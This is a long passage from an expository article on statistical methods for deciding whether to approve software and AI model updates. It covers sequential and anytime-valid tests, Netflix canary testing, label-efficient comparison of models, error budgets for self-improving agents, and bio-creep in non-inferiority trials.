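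Requiring a candidate to pass every test reduces power. If a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of five independent tests, it has only a 33% chance of passing them all. Zhang and colleagues found a more basic limit when they tried their rule on small networks that recognize handwritten digits. In a second round of runs, the candidates classified about 95.5% of fresh images correctly and the incumbent 94.8%, but no candidate passed. The test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit and used a bound based solely on the range of the loss. With 36 images, that bound extends 41 percentage points from the measured difference, and the tolerance was 3 points. A candidate whose measured performance equaled the incumbent's would need about 6,700 images per digit to pass.

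### Netflix's canary tests

In a canary test, a company gives a new software version to a small random group of users while a control group keeps the old one. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, describe canary tests at Netflix that raise alarms with an anytime-valid guarantee. One measure is the delay between pressing play and the start of the video.

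Comparing average delays would miss some serious regressions. Suppose every video starts after 2 seconds with the old version. With the new one, 90% start after 1.5 seconds and 10% after 6.5. The average is still 2 seconds, but one viewer in ten waits more than three times as long. Long delays probably drive away more viewers than short ones attract, and Netflix's engineers regard even infrequent long delays as a severe regression.

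Lindon and colleagues therefore test for stochastic ordering. Let F(x) be the share of videos that start within x seconds. The null hypothesis is that the candidate is at least as good at every threshold:

F_candidate(x) ≥ F_incumbent(x) for all x.

In the example, 100% of videos start within 3 seconds with the old version and 90% with the new one, so the hypothesis is false. The hypothesis is true exactly when the candidate's expected loss is no higher than the incumbent's under every loss function that never falls as the delay grows. Engineers who disagree about how bad a 6-second delay is can therefore all use the same test. But an alarm means only that the candidate is worse under at least one of these loss functions. The new version in the example is faster for 90% of viewers, so someone must still judge whether to withdraw it.

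The test draws a band around each version's measured curve F. The two bands contain both true curves at all thresholds and all times, with a probability of at least 1 − α, and the alarm goes off when they separate in the harmful direction. After n measurements, the band extends

0.85 √[(log log(en) + 0.8 log(1612/a)) / n]

to each side, where e is the base of natural logarithms and a is half of α, since there are two bands. At the 5% level and 1,000 measurements per version, this is 8.9 percentage points. The measured shares must then differ by almost 18 points at some threshold to set off the alarm. After 100,000 measurements per version, a gap of 1.8 points is enough.

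Netflix has enough traffic for this to work quickly. In one canary test, the sequential test detected longer delays at the 1% level after about 65 seconds. The median delay had risen by between 11 and 255 milliseconds. In another, a bug stopped videos from playing on several types of device, and the alarm took 11 seconds. The test monitored the time between successful starts, which grows when fewer videos start. Netflix's earlier method, which used fixed-sample tests, would have taken 30 minutes or more. Checking those tests continuously would have brought back the problem of repeated looks. Lindon and colleagues simulated 100 comparisons of identical versions at the 5% level. Two fixed-sample tests, checked continuously, raised 64 and 57 false alarms, and the sequential test raised none.

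If there is no regression, the sequential test will usually run forever. Lindon and colleagues add a second stopping rule, which accepts the candidate when the upper limit on its shortfall is below a tolerance τ at every threshold. Acceptance is a non-inferiority verdict, unlike a decision to stop waiting for an alarm. At the 5% level with τ = 2 percentage points, the test is sure to end in an alarm or an acceptance only after about 330,000 measurements per version. The tolerance limits the share of extra slow starts but not how slow they are, so up to an extra 2% of all videos could take a minute to load. It bounds the risk difference Δ only if the loss has a known maximum, in which case Δ is at most τ times the range of the loss.

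Some failures also don't appear within a test of a few seconds. A memory leak, for example, makes a program use more and more memory until it crashes, perhaps hours later. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) develops confidence sequences for canary tests of this kind and applies them to devices split evenly between two software versions. According to the paper, several earlier sequential tests assume that the ratio between the two versions' failure rates stays constant, which is false when failures occur because memory gradually runs out.

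### Running both versions on the same cases

Each Netflix device runs only one version, so some of the measured difference comes from differences between devices. A developer who can run both versions on the same cases removes this source of noise. The variance of the difference in loss on a case is

Var(candidate) + Var(incumbent) − 2 Cov(candidate, incumbent),

and the covariance is usually large because both versions find the same cases hard. Suppose that each version errs on 10% of cases, and that on 4% of cases exactly one of them errs. On separate samples, the variance is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. On the same cases it is 0.04, so the developer needs between four and five times fewer cases for the same precision. To benefit, the developer has to use a method that adapts to the observed variance, such as betting or an empirical-Bernstein sequence. The range-only bound in the digits experiment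 would be no narrower.

Where pairing is impossible, earlier measurements of the same device can partly replace it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference* (Lindon, Ham and colleagues, 2024) uses regression to subtract from each device's delay the part predicted by its delay before the experiment. The two delays had a correlation of about 0.7, so this removed roughly half of the variance. In simulations built from Netflix data, the average number of observations needed to detect a difference fell from 9,350 to 4,120.

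A paired test may not show which model is better. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) applied an anytime-valid paired test to nine pairs of language models ranked next to each other on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Five of the pairs remained unresolved. Models that generate text by random sampling are even harder to compare, because the same model can answer a question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

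### Ignoring the cases on which the versions agree

Running two models often takes little compute, but finding out which is right may require a person to label the case with the correct answer. Balachandran's procedure, DISCERN, reduces the number of labels by using the fact that two versions that make the same prediction have the same loss, whatever the correct answer is. This holds if the loss depends only on the prediction and the correct answer.

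Let D be the candidate's loss minus the incumbent's on a case. Let A be 1 if the predictions differ and 0 if they are the same, and let ρ be the disagreement rate, the probability that A = 1. Whenever A = 0, D is also 0, so D always equals D × A. Averaging over all cases gives

Δ = E[D] = E[D × A].

If losses lie between 0 and B, then D is never larger than B in either direction, and it is nonzero on at most a fraction ρ of cases. Therefore

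|Δ| ≤ Bρ.

With the 0/1 loss, B is 1, so two versions that disagree on 0.4% of requests differ in accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. A developer can establish this without any labels.

DISCERN first tries to approve the candidate by running both versions on live requests and keeping a confidence sequence for ρ. It approves as soon as B times the sequence's upper limit falls below ε. For a tolerance of 1%, about 370 requests in a row without a disagreement would be enough evidence at the 2.5% level. DISCERN's general-purpose sequence needs more requests, but unlabelled ones are easy to collect.

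If the versions disagree too often for this, Balachandran has people label a random selection of the disagreements. Each one goes to a labeller with some probability π, and a labelled case counts 1/π times:

Z = A × L × D / π,

where L is 1 if the case receives a label and 0 otherwise. If π is 0.25, each labelled disagreement counts four times, to make up for the three that on average go unlabelled. The mean of Z is then exactly Δ. A second confidence sequence, built from these values, leads to approval when its upper limit falls below ε and to an alarm when its lower limit rises above zero. The two confidence sequences share the error budget δ.

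The probability π may vary from case to case. For example, another model could pick out the disagreements that look most suspicious. A bad choice of π wastes labels but does not affect the guarantee, provided π never falls below a fixed minimum. Without a minimum, the weights 1/π, and therefore the losses, could grow without limit.

However, the decision to label a case must not depend on its outcome. Balachandran warns against labelling cases because a user complained. Suppose that two equally good versions disagree on 4% of requests, and that each is right on half of these. Users see only the incumbent's answers, and they complain about half of its errors. The team labels every complaint plus a random 25% of the other disagreements, and weights every labelled case by four. The cases on which the candidate is wrong add 2% × 0.25 × 4 = 2 percentage points to the estimate of Δ. Those on which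 the incumbent is wrong subtract 2% × 0.625 × 4 = 5 points. The candidate therefore appears to be 3 points better, although the two versions are equally good. Collecting more data makes the estimate more precise but does not remove this bias.

### What the labels cost

Suppose the versions disagree on 5% of requests and the tolerance is 1%. The candidate loses half of the disagreements if Δ is zero and 60% if Δ is 1%. Telling these two cases apart takes about 150 labelled disagreements, as in the earlier example of a candidate that wins 60%. A developer who labels requests at random finds one disagreement in every 20, and so must label about 3,000 requests.

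In general, the candidate's share of lost disagreements differs from one half by ε/(2ρ), and detecting a gap of this size takes on the order of ρ²/ε² labels. Labelling at random takes 1/ρ times as many, or on the order of ρ/ε². Balachandran proves that neither rate can be improved. Any valid procedure needs at least on the order of ρ²/ε² labels to approve reliably once ρ is at least 2ε, and any procedure that ignores the disagreements on unlabelled requests needs at least on the order of ρ/ε².

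Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models. In 715 of these, the candidate was a version of a text, document or image classifier that had been retrained, compressed or trained on corrupted labels. The other 70 pairs were fine-tuned Pythia language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, also used for classification. Because the correct answers were already known, Balachandran could replay the data as more than 14,000 streams of requests and compare DISCERN's verdicts with the truth.

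The 95% confidence sequence excluded the true Δ in only one of the 4,290 streams in the main set. DISCERN raised an alarm within 5,000 requests for 651 of 660 streams with a regression of at least 2 points, and it raised no false alarms. With a tolerance of 1%, it approved the update without any labels in 56% of the 1,672 audits of benign updates. The 163 benign audits with disagreement rates above 1% used a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when the same kind of confidence sequence used labels from every request.

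The 56% depends heavily on which updates Balachandran chose. Most of the benign ones were small changes to a classifier's final layer, and the typical disagreement rate was at most 0.05%. The fine-tuned language models disagreed on up to 31% of cases. For the smaller language models, even compressed copies needed a median of 24 labels. A team that makes larger changes can expect fewer approvals without labels.

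The experiments also do not confirm the ρ²/ε² rate, since the number of labels grew in proportion to ρ rather than ρ². The growth was linear because, at this tolerance, the term of the bound that depends on the range of Z was larger than the term that depends on its variance. The fitted line, about 20,000ρ labels, also implies that each audit ran for at least 20,000 requests, while random labelling reached a verdict after about 2,900. DISCERN therefore saves labels by using more traffic, which suits a busy service but not one that receives a few hundred requests a day.

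The method does not cover open-ended text that a person or another model grades. Two versions of a chatbot rarely produce exactly the same answer, so ρ would be close to 1 and the bound |Δ| ≤ Bρ would rule out almost no values of Δ. Balachandran extends the bound to losses that change smoothly with a numerical output, such as a confidence score, but leaves free text as an open problem.

### A gate for an agent that edits its own prompt

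ZayxShawn uses disagreements for a stricter purpose, to approve only improvements. PACE is the betting gate from the previous section, with a stake of 0.5 and α = 0.05. PACE rejects the edit if the 40 test problems run out before the wealth reaches 20.

The experiments described at the start had no large improvement to find. In another set, ZayxShawn gave Qwen2.5 models a harmful instruction that the proposed edits could remove, so each run contained one large real gain among many useless changes. The table compares PACE with a greedy rule that keeps every edit that raises the score. Each row averages five runs, and an approval counts as false if accuracy on 120 fresh problems did not rise.

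| Model size (parameters) | Rule | Approvals per run | False approvals | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Greedy | 3.4 | 42% | +57 |
| 1.5 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +57 |
| 3 billion | Greedy | 3.0 | 30% | +54 |
| 3 billion | PACE | 1.0 | 0% | +74 |

The greedy results for the larger model had a standard deviation of 30 points across runs, so PACE's 20-point advantage may be due to chance. PACE also needed about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped early. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample did as well as PACE on accuracy and false approvals, so these runs are better evidence for paired testing than for anytime validity.

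PACE made only ten approvals in the table. Even with no false ones among them, the long-run share of its approvals that are false could be as high as 26% at the usual 95% confidence. In the runs without a large gain to find, PACE approved one edit in total for each of the two smaller models and none for the largest.

The planted gain was also unusually easy to detect. At this stake, approval takes eight straight wins, ten wins with one loss, or eleven with two. A candidate must therefore lead by at least eight problems at some point, which is 20% of the test. An edit that truly raised accuracy by 3 points would almost never pass. ZayxShawn saw a milder form of this with a planted gain of about 18 points, of which PACE kept 14 on average. The greedy rule kept all 18, but 17% of its approvals were false. A gate with 40 problems can protect an agent from useless edits, but it will also block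 most of the modest improvements still available to a mature system.

PACE's guarantee covers each candidate separately, not the whole run, and reusing the same 40 problems may break its assumptions. ZayxShawn tested only prompt edits, with one family of models and one source of proposals. Some runs used two other sets of questions and gave similar results.

A larger study suggests that the greedy rule accepts a smaller, though still substantial, share of useless updates in other settings. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) tested updates to conventional classifiers on five collections of data sets, some of them clinical. Between 12.5% and 25.6% of the updates that the greedy rule accepted brought no improvement on separate data. The rate was 38 to 64% for updates with a measured gain of half a percentage point or less, and at most 4% for gains above two points. Sunaryono's gate, which requires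 a lower bound on the gain to exceed a set margin, reduced the share of accepted updates that brought no improvement to 1.7% or less in every collection. It does this largely by rejecting updates with small, uncertain gains, some of which are real.

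## Error budgets for an unlimited series of updates

Each gate described so far judges one candidate at a time and has a small chance of approving a bad one. Over many updates these chances accumulate. If every candidate is bad and each passes independently with probability η, the probability that at least one of G candidates has passed is

1 − (1 − η)ᴳ.

For η = 5%, this is 23% after 5 updates, 51% after 14 and 99.4% after 100. Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026) use this formula in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* to show that testing every update at the same confidence level does not protect a system that keeps changing. The result hardly changes if one in ten candidates is a true improvement, as in the earlier example of 1,000 candidates.

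### A guarantee for the whole series

The remedy is to fix a total error budget δ in advance and give each test a part of it. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, prove that this works for systems that improve themselves. A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. Their method, SGM, replaces the proof with a statistical test. If α_k is the significance level of the kth test, the theorem has three premises:

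1. Given everything that happened before the kth test, including how the developer chose the candidate, a candidate that is no better than the incumbent passes with probability at most α_k.
2. The developer fixes α_k before seeing any data from the kth test. The level may depend on the results of earlier tests.
3. However the tests turn out, the levels α₁ + α₂ + … never add up to more than δ.

The probability of ever approving a candidate that is no better than the incumbent is therefore at most δ, even if the updates never stop.

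To prove this, we first bound the probability of a false approval at the kth test. Given the history, this probability is at most α_k if the candidate is no better, and zero if it is better. Averaged over all possible histories, it is therefore at most the expected value of α_k. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, so the probability of any false approval is at most the expected value of α₁ + α₂ + …, which is at most δ.

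The tests need not be independent, because adding up their error probabilities covers the worst case. If two tests each have a 2.5% chance of a false approval, the chance of at least one is 2.5% if the errors always coincide, 4.9% if they are independent and 5% if they never coincide. Tests in a series of updates are practically never independent, since each result determines the next incumbent and developers propose new candidates based on what failed. The theorem still holds, provided each test is valid for the candidate that the developer actually chose, which fresh data ensure. If the developer picked the candidate because it did well on the same test cases, the true chance of a false approval may be far above α_k, and dividing the budget differently will not fix this.

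If the loss and the kind of case stay the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ every approved update lowers the risk. The tests in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also give a lower limit on the gain from each approved update. (A harness is everything in an agent except the language model, such as its prompts, tools and code.) With probability at least 1 minus the sum of the tests' error probabilities, the total gain is at least the sum of these limits. This again requires no assumption of independence.

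### Dividing the budget

An unlimited series needs levels that shrink quickly enough to have a finite sum. One choice that Wu and colleagues suggest is

α_k = δ / [k(k + 1)].

If the kth test has level δ/[k(k + 1)], the first K levels add up to δ × [1 − 1/(K + 1)], which is always below δ, because 1/[k(k + 1)] = 1/k − 1/(k + 1). With δ = 0.05, the first test has a level of 0.025, so the wealth in a betting gate must reach 40 instead of 20. For the hundredth test, it must reach 202,000.

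Wealth grows exponentially when the candidate is better, so a much higher threshold takes only moderately more disagreements to reach. For the earlier candidate with a 60% win rate, the logarithm of its wealth rises by an average of 0.0201 per disagreement at λ = 0.2. Its threshold is 40 if it comes first and 202,000 if it comes hundredth. The logarithms of these thresholds are 3.7 and 12.2, so it needs about 183 disagreements in the first case and 607 in the second. That is 3.3 times as many disagreements for a threshold 5,000 times as high. If it came ten-thousandth, it would need about 1,064.

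The table compares several schedules for 100 candidates of this kind, all with δ = 0.05. In the second row, H is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2.

| Level of the kth test | Works without a known end | Disagreements for the 1st | Disagreements for the 100th | Total for all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ/100 | no | 377 | 377 | 38,000 |
| δ/(kH) | no | 231 | 459 | 41,000 |
| δ/[k(k + 1)] | yes | 183 | 607 | 51,000 |
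| 6δ/(π²k²) | yes | 173 | 631 | 53,000 |
| 5% every time (no lifetime guarantee) | yes | 149 | 149 | 15,000 |

A team that knows how many updates it will test can use about a quarter less data by dividing the error budget equally among them. Over the whole series, the lifetime guarantee requires roughly 2.5 to 3.6 times as much data as testing each update at 5%.

The index k counts every test that the team starts, including those that fail or are interrupted. If restarting the software reset the count, the team could spend the same budget repeatedly. SGM first screens candidates on separate development data, so that it doesn't spend budget testing hopeless ones.

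All these figures assume that the supply of fresh cases grows as the levels shrink. Wu and colleagues calculated what happens if it doesn't. In their example, a candidate wins 55% of disagreements, and the gate may use at most 512 of them and checks the results three times. At a level of 5%, the candidate has a 29% chance of passing. On the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], this chance falls to 4.6% at the tenth test and 1.0% at the fortieth. Their stake of 0.2 is partly responsible, because wealth does not grow at that stake when the win rate is 55%. But even the best possible test would pass the candidate only 15% of the time at the tenth test and 4% at the fortieth. A gate with the same number of cases for every candidate will eventually reject nearly everything except large improvements.

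### What SGM's experiments show

Wu and colleagues ran a controlled experiment on a numerical integration program with seven settings, from coarse to fine. The program's score was the share of 36 problems it solved accurately enough. Each of the 2,000 runs had 40 rounds, and each round included a random proposal to change the setting. A simple rule adopted any setting that did better on eight sampled problems. It made at least one false approval in 76.5% of the runs, and in each of those runs it adopted a change that made the program worse. SGM made no false approvals in any run. Its final score was slightly higher than the simple rule's, 77.7% against 75.8%, but it used 8.9 times as many evaluations.

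A gate that tested every candidate at 5%, with no lifetime budget, also made no false approvals and needed fewer evaluations than SGM. The experiment therefore supports careful testing in general, but provides little evidence about the value of an error budget. When the researchers demanded greater accuracy from the integration program, even the simple rule made no false approvals, so the extra testing had no benefit.

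The two gates do differ in the simulations with artificial candidates, where the 5% gate made at least one false approval in 3.4 to 4.0% of runs, depending on the setting, and SGM did so in 0.15 to 0.20%. Errors accumulated slowly because a screening step removed most useless candidates, and the test passed only about 1% of the rest. Nearly all the false approvals that SGM avoided were of changes with no effect. The 5% gate adopted a harmful change in at most one run out of 2,000.

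Avoiding these mostly harmless errors also meant approving fewer real improvements, and the loss depended on the size of the improvements available. When the larger ones were easy to detect, SGM approved an average of 5.0 improvements per run and the 5% gate 5.4. When the improvements were small, SGM approved 0.3 and the 5% gate 1.3, so the lifetime guarantee meant losing about three quarters of the improvements. In that case, a team that can tolerate some useless updates is better off with the 5% gate.

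Wu and colleagues also ran SGM while training an image classifier, but for only two updates. The first candidate won 3,941 of 4,895 disagreements and became the incumbent. The second, trained from the first, won 401 of 806, and SGM rejected it.

*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) puts a gate with a fixed error budget into a larger system for coding agents. On 52 software problems, the system's additions raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. These gains are weak evidence on their own. Even if the additions caused no new failures, the four changed results with the first model would all be improvements by chance one time in 16.

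### Simulating the fresh data

Sun and colleagues apply an error budget to AI analysts, agents that analyze data and reach a yes-or-no conclusion. One analyst decides whether a test drug delivers its active substance to the body the same way as a reference drug, and the other decides whether to launch a new feature in a shopping app. A version is bad if it too often reports an effect, or an equivalence, that does not exist.

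Their method, continual validation, never runs out of fresh data because it simulates them. The validator freezes each proposed version and then generates new data sets in which the correct answer is known to be no. It counts how often the version answers yes, calculates an upper confidence bound on this error rate, and deploys the version only if the bound is at most 4.52% in every simulated scenario. The rth update may use an error probability of

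δ_r = 6(δ − δ₀) / (π²r²).

These shares add up to δ − δ₀ because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. The total δ is 0.5%, of which δ₀, 0.1%, is set aside for checking a standard reference analysis. The probability of ever deploying a version with an error rate above 4.52% in a simulated scenario is therefore at most 0.5%, however the developer chooses the updates. The limit is below 5% to allow for this remaining risk. Even if a version above the limit were deployed and always wrong, the error probability of any single decision would be at most 0.0452 + 0.9548 × 0.005, just under 5%.

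As with the betting gate, the amount of data grows with the logarithm of the number of updates. If an update's true error rate is one percentage point below the limit, then by the paper's formula about 24,000 simulated data sets per scenario are enough for the first update and about 58,000 for the hundredth.

In the experiments, a language model proposed one update in each of ten rounds, and each method had 20 runs. With no validation, error rates reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the app analyst. With continual validation, they never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively. The final versions had 82% and 96% of the statistical power achieved by the same developer with an ideal gate, which used nearly exact estimates of each version's true error rate.

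In one run, the developer proposed checking the app data every day, but these repeated looks raised the error rate to 17%. The validator rejected this plan and passed the developer's next one, which allowed an early launch only when the evidence was very strong and used an adjusted threshold on the last day.

Another gate in the comparison approved any version whose power had demonstrably increased. An error budget controls only the quantity that the gate tests, so this gate did not limit the app analyst's error rate, which reached 81.7%. A version that gives positive answers more often has more power but also makes more errors.

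The guarantee also covers only the scenarios the validator simulates. Outside them, the drug analyst's error rate stayed within 5% in at least 666 of 690 scenarios and reached 5.8% in the worst. Simulation suits statistical decisions, where one can construct data with a known answer. The requests people will make of a chatbot are much harder to simulate.

### Limiting the share of false approvals

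The alternative to a lifetime guarantee is to limit the share of approvals that are false. A gate with a fixed level can't guarantee this, but one that adjusts its level to the number of approvals it has made can limit the expected value of that share, called the false discovery rate.

Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, give a simple rule. If the gate has already approved R candidates, the level for the kth test is

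α_k = q γ_k (R + 1),

where q is the permitted share and the γ_k are fixed numbers that add up to at most 1. The gate approves the candidate if its e-value reaches 1/α_k. Suppose q is 5%, γ_k is 1/[k(k + 1)], and the gate has approved 30 of the first 99 candidates. The hundredth test then has a level 31 times as high as under the lifetime schedule. Its threshold falls from 202,000 to about 6,500, and a candidate that wins 60% of disagreements needs about 436 of them instead of 607.

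The proof adds up each false approval's contribution to the false share, which is 1 divided by the final number of approvals. If the kth candidate passes, that final number is at least R + 1, so the contribution is at most 1/(R + 1). A candidate with e-value E_k passes only if α_k E_k is at least 1, so its contribution is at most α_k E_k / (R + 1), which equals q γ_k E_k. For a candidate that is no better, E_k has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected contributions add up to at most q.

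This argument does not require independence either. It uses a property that p-values lack, so the corresponding rule for p-values with unknown dependence needs stricter levels, about five times stricter at the hundredth test. If no candidate is an improvement, every approval is false, so the false share of approvals is 100% as soon as the gate approves anything. Limiting the expected share to 5% is then the same as limiting the probability of any false approval to 5%.

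### TRUST

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) develops a gate of this kind, called TRUST, for agents that edit their own prompts, memory and workflows. An approval counts as false if the candidate is worse than the incumbent by ε or more. The false evolution rate is the expected share of approvals that are false.

TRUST starts with a balance B₁ = q. At the kth test it makes a fraction ρ_k of the balance available and sets

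α_k = ρ_k B_k (R + 1),

up to a fixed maximum. It then deducts α_k / (R + 1) from the balance. With q = 0.30 and 30 rounds, the default is to deduct 0.01 each time. The first candidate is tested at a level of 1%, which means a threshold of 100. After three approvals, the same deduction buys a level of 4% and a threshold of 25. The balance never goes up, but each approval makes the remaining budget go further.

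A language model can raise or lower ρ_k for a candidate based on the history. It does so before the test data arrive, so a poor choice wastes error budget but does not weaken the guarantee.

Gao and colleagues tested TRUST on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, using two language models. They ran each combination of benchmark and model five times, with 30 rounds per run. The validation set had 200 examples, and they corrected for its repeated use. On average, 45.59% of the greedy rule's approvals brought no improvement on separate test data, compared with 2.78% for TRUST.

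Despite this difference, the final scores were close. The greedy agents gained an average of 23.6 percentage points over their starting scores, and the TRUST agents gained 24.8. The greedy rule accepted many useless updates, but it also accepted 38 to 60% of the true improvements, while TRUST accepted 11 to 21%. TRUST's clearer advantage was stability. Its agents' largest decline during a run averaged 0.05 points, compared with 5.0 points for the greedy agents.

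The 2.78% is far below the limit TRUST guarantees, which with the experiment's settings was an expected 30% of approvals losing 10 points or more. PACE, the betting gate that bounds only the error for each candidate, had a share of 1.1%, so TRUST's low share is probably largely due to cautious individual tests. PACE's average gain was 22.4 points.

One version of SGM, which aims for a lifetime guarantee, approved no updates, and another approved only three across all its runs. This is partly because SGM had to show a true improvement, while TRUST only had to rule out a loss of 10 points. Still, 200 examples are too few for a lifetime guarantee with these tests.

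### When one bad approval is too many

A lifetime guarantee is the right target when a single bad version could do harm that no later improvement makes up for, as with software that sets drug doses or an agent with permission to delete customer records. The rule for limiting the share is unsuitable here because it becomes more lenient with each approval, and a dosing program's good updates don't justify examining the next one less carefully. After 30 approvals, the rule tests the next candidate at a level 31 times as high as it would have with none.

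Xu and Ramdas recommend the false discovery rate for choosing promising candidates for more thorough study, such as drugs before clinical trials or software features before release. The same reasoning applies to prompt edits that face a canary test after the gate and are easy to reverse. If the most likely error is a useless edit, a lifetime guarantee mainly prevents harmless mistakes, as in SGM's simulations, while blocking real improvements.

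Neither target accounts for how much harm an update does. A team can partly correct for this by requiring every candidate to pass two tests. One has a lifetime error budget and covers only serious failures, and the other limits the share of approvals that do not improve average quality.

The definition of an error also matters. Balachandran applies a lifetime error budget to approvals within a tolerance, so approving a useless update does not count as a false approval or use up the budget, but small permitted losses can add up.

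### Does bounded risk also limit improvement?

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a system with a finite error budget must eventually stop improving. Let δ_n be the probability that the gate approves a bad candidate at step n, and p_n the probability that it approves a good one. If good and bad candidates can look alike to the gate, then

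p_n ≤ C δ_nᵝ,

where C and β depend on how much the two groups overlap, and β is less than 1. The reason is that any result which is rare among bad candidates is then also fairly rare among good ones, so a stricter gate loses both.

Suppose δ_n shrinks like 1/n², as the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)] does, or like any other power of n with a finite sum. If the overlap is fixed and large enough to satisfy the theorem's condition, the p_n also have a finite sum, so the expected number of approved improvements is finite even in an endless series of updates. Scrivens notes an exception for schedules that shrink more slowly, such as 1/(n ln² n), but even then approvals become extremely rare.

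A gate that keeps to such a budget may approve very few good candidates. If its measurements of good and bad candidates follow bell curves one standard deviation apart, then with δ = 0.05 and the schedule δ/[k(k + 1)], the best possible gate approves a good first candidate 17% of the time. Even if every candidate in an unlimited series is good, it makes less than one approval on average. For the same overlap, Scrivens calculates that the best division of the budget allows at most about 87 approvals in a million steps. That figure assumes a budget of 1, which allows one expected false approval and so provides no lifetime guarantee. With a budget of 0.05, the ceiling is about 8.

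This result depends on the overlap between the bell curves staying fixed, but a gate that tests candidates on fresh cases can reduce the overlap by using more cases. If one candidate wins 60% of disagreements and another wins 50%, the expected difference in their share of wins is 10 percentage points. After 25 disagreements, the standard deviation of the share is also 10 points, so the bell curves are one standard deviation apart, as in the example. After 100 disagreements they are two standard deviations apart, and after n disagreements 0.2√n. With the same budget of 0.05, a gate that used about 710 disagreements per candidate could approve half of the good ones in a series of a million, which would be 500,000 approvals instead of 8.

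The theorem therefore does not apply when the evidence per update grows. It still applies to any gate that judges every candidate on the same limited information, such as a classifier that reads a description of the change or a test suite that never grows. Scrivens extends it to overlaps that vary over time, but only if the separation between good and bad candidates never exceeds some fixed limit. Wu and colleagues similarly prove that the total number of approvals is finite if there is a fixed limit on the strength of the evidence from each test, and they note that growing evidence can fall outside this result.

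Tests need more cases as the system improves. The number needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of updates if candidates keep winning 60% of disagreements and disagreements stay equally common. But risk cannot fall below zero, so the remaining improvements must eventually become small. Suppose the incumbent errs on 1% of cases and a candidate corrects half of these errors without adding any. With a stake of 0.5, the hundredth test requires 31 straight wins, which takes about 6,200 cases because the versions disagree on only 0.5% of them. If the incumbent errs on 0.1% of cases, the test takes about 62,000. Cai and colleagues prove more generally that the number of evaluations any valid method needs in the worst case grows at least in proportion to 1/u, where u is the gap between the incumbent's score and a perfect one.

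Scrivens's measure of improvement also counts approved updates without considering how much each one reduces risk. When losses have a known maximum, the total reduction in risk cannot exceed the initial risk, and a few large updates may achieve most of it. A system that stops after these misses little further reduction. Stopping matters more if the tasks keep changing, because there is then always something new to improve.

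Scrivens recommends replacing statistical gates with mathematical verification. The simplest verifier accepts any change that keeps the model's parameters within a certain distance of a version known to be safe. Within that distance, the model's behavior cannot change by more than the safety margin, so the probability of a false approval is zero. In a test on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, all 50 changes within the distance were safe, meaning that a standard measure of prediction error stayed below twice its original value. However, this distance relied on an estimate of how quickly the model's behavior can change. For a model the size of Qwen-7B, the distance that Scrivens can prove safe allows only about two steps of training. This kind of verifier also shows only that a change is harmless, so a developer who wants improvements still needs a statistical test to find them.

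## How small permitted losses add up

A system can get much worse even if a gate with a tolerance never makes a false approval. Suppose the incumbent answers 90% of requests correctly and the tolerance is 1 percentage point. A candidate that answers 89.1% correctly is within the tolerance, so approving it is correct. It then becomes the incumbent, and the next candidate only has to be within a point of 89.1%. Twenty correct approvals can lower accuracy by up to 20 points, to about 70%. The lifetime guarantee does not prevent this, because it limits the probability of a false approval and none of these approvals is false.

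If the system keeps handling the same kind of cases, the total change in risk is the sum of the risk differences. After K correct approvals, this sum is less than Kε. It comes close to Kε only if nearly every candidate is slightly worse than the last. That is unlikely when a team is only trying to improve quality, since some gains will offset the losses. It is more likely when the team has another reason for each change, such as moving to a cheaper model every few months.

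More test data makes the decline faster. If two versions disagree on 5% of cases, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs about 12,400 cases to have an 80% chance of approving a candidate that loses half a point, and about 309,000 for one that loses 0.9 points. A small team's test will therefore block most candidates that use up much of the tolerance, while a busy service can collect enough cases to approve them reliably.

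### Bio-creep in drug trials

Medical statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. It comes from non-inferiority trials, which test whether a new treatment is worse than the standard one by less than a set margin. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe how a slightly inferior treatment passes, becomes the control in the next generation of trials, and so lowers the standard for later treatments.

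Regulators try to keep the margins small. According to *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, a margin should preserve some of the control's effect, typically at least half, and should not exceed the smallest clinically acceptable difference. Preserving half is a weak safeguard over several generations. If each new drug kept half the effect of its control, the third new drug would have an eighth of the original effect. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine prevention trials, recommends basing the margin partly on the trials that first compared the control drug with a placebo.

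Bio-creep can also result from faulty tests. If 10% of participants switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups become more alike. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that this can raise the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority from 2.5% to between 8% and 10%. A canary test would have the same flaw if some devices assigned the new version were still running the old one. Better testing fixes this flaw, but it does not prevent losses that the margin permits.

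### Acceptable updates with several measures

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied bio-creep in medical software, where a manufacturer can propose changes far more often than a drug company can. They judge each version on several measures of performance, such as sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). Let m_k(f) be version f's value on the kth measure, with higher values better, and let ε_k be the tolerance for that measure. Replacing f with g is acceptable if

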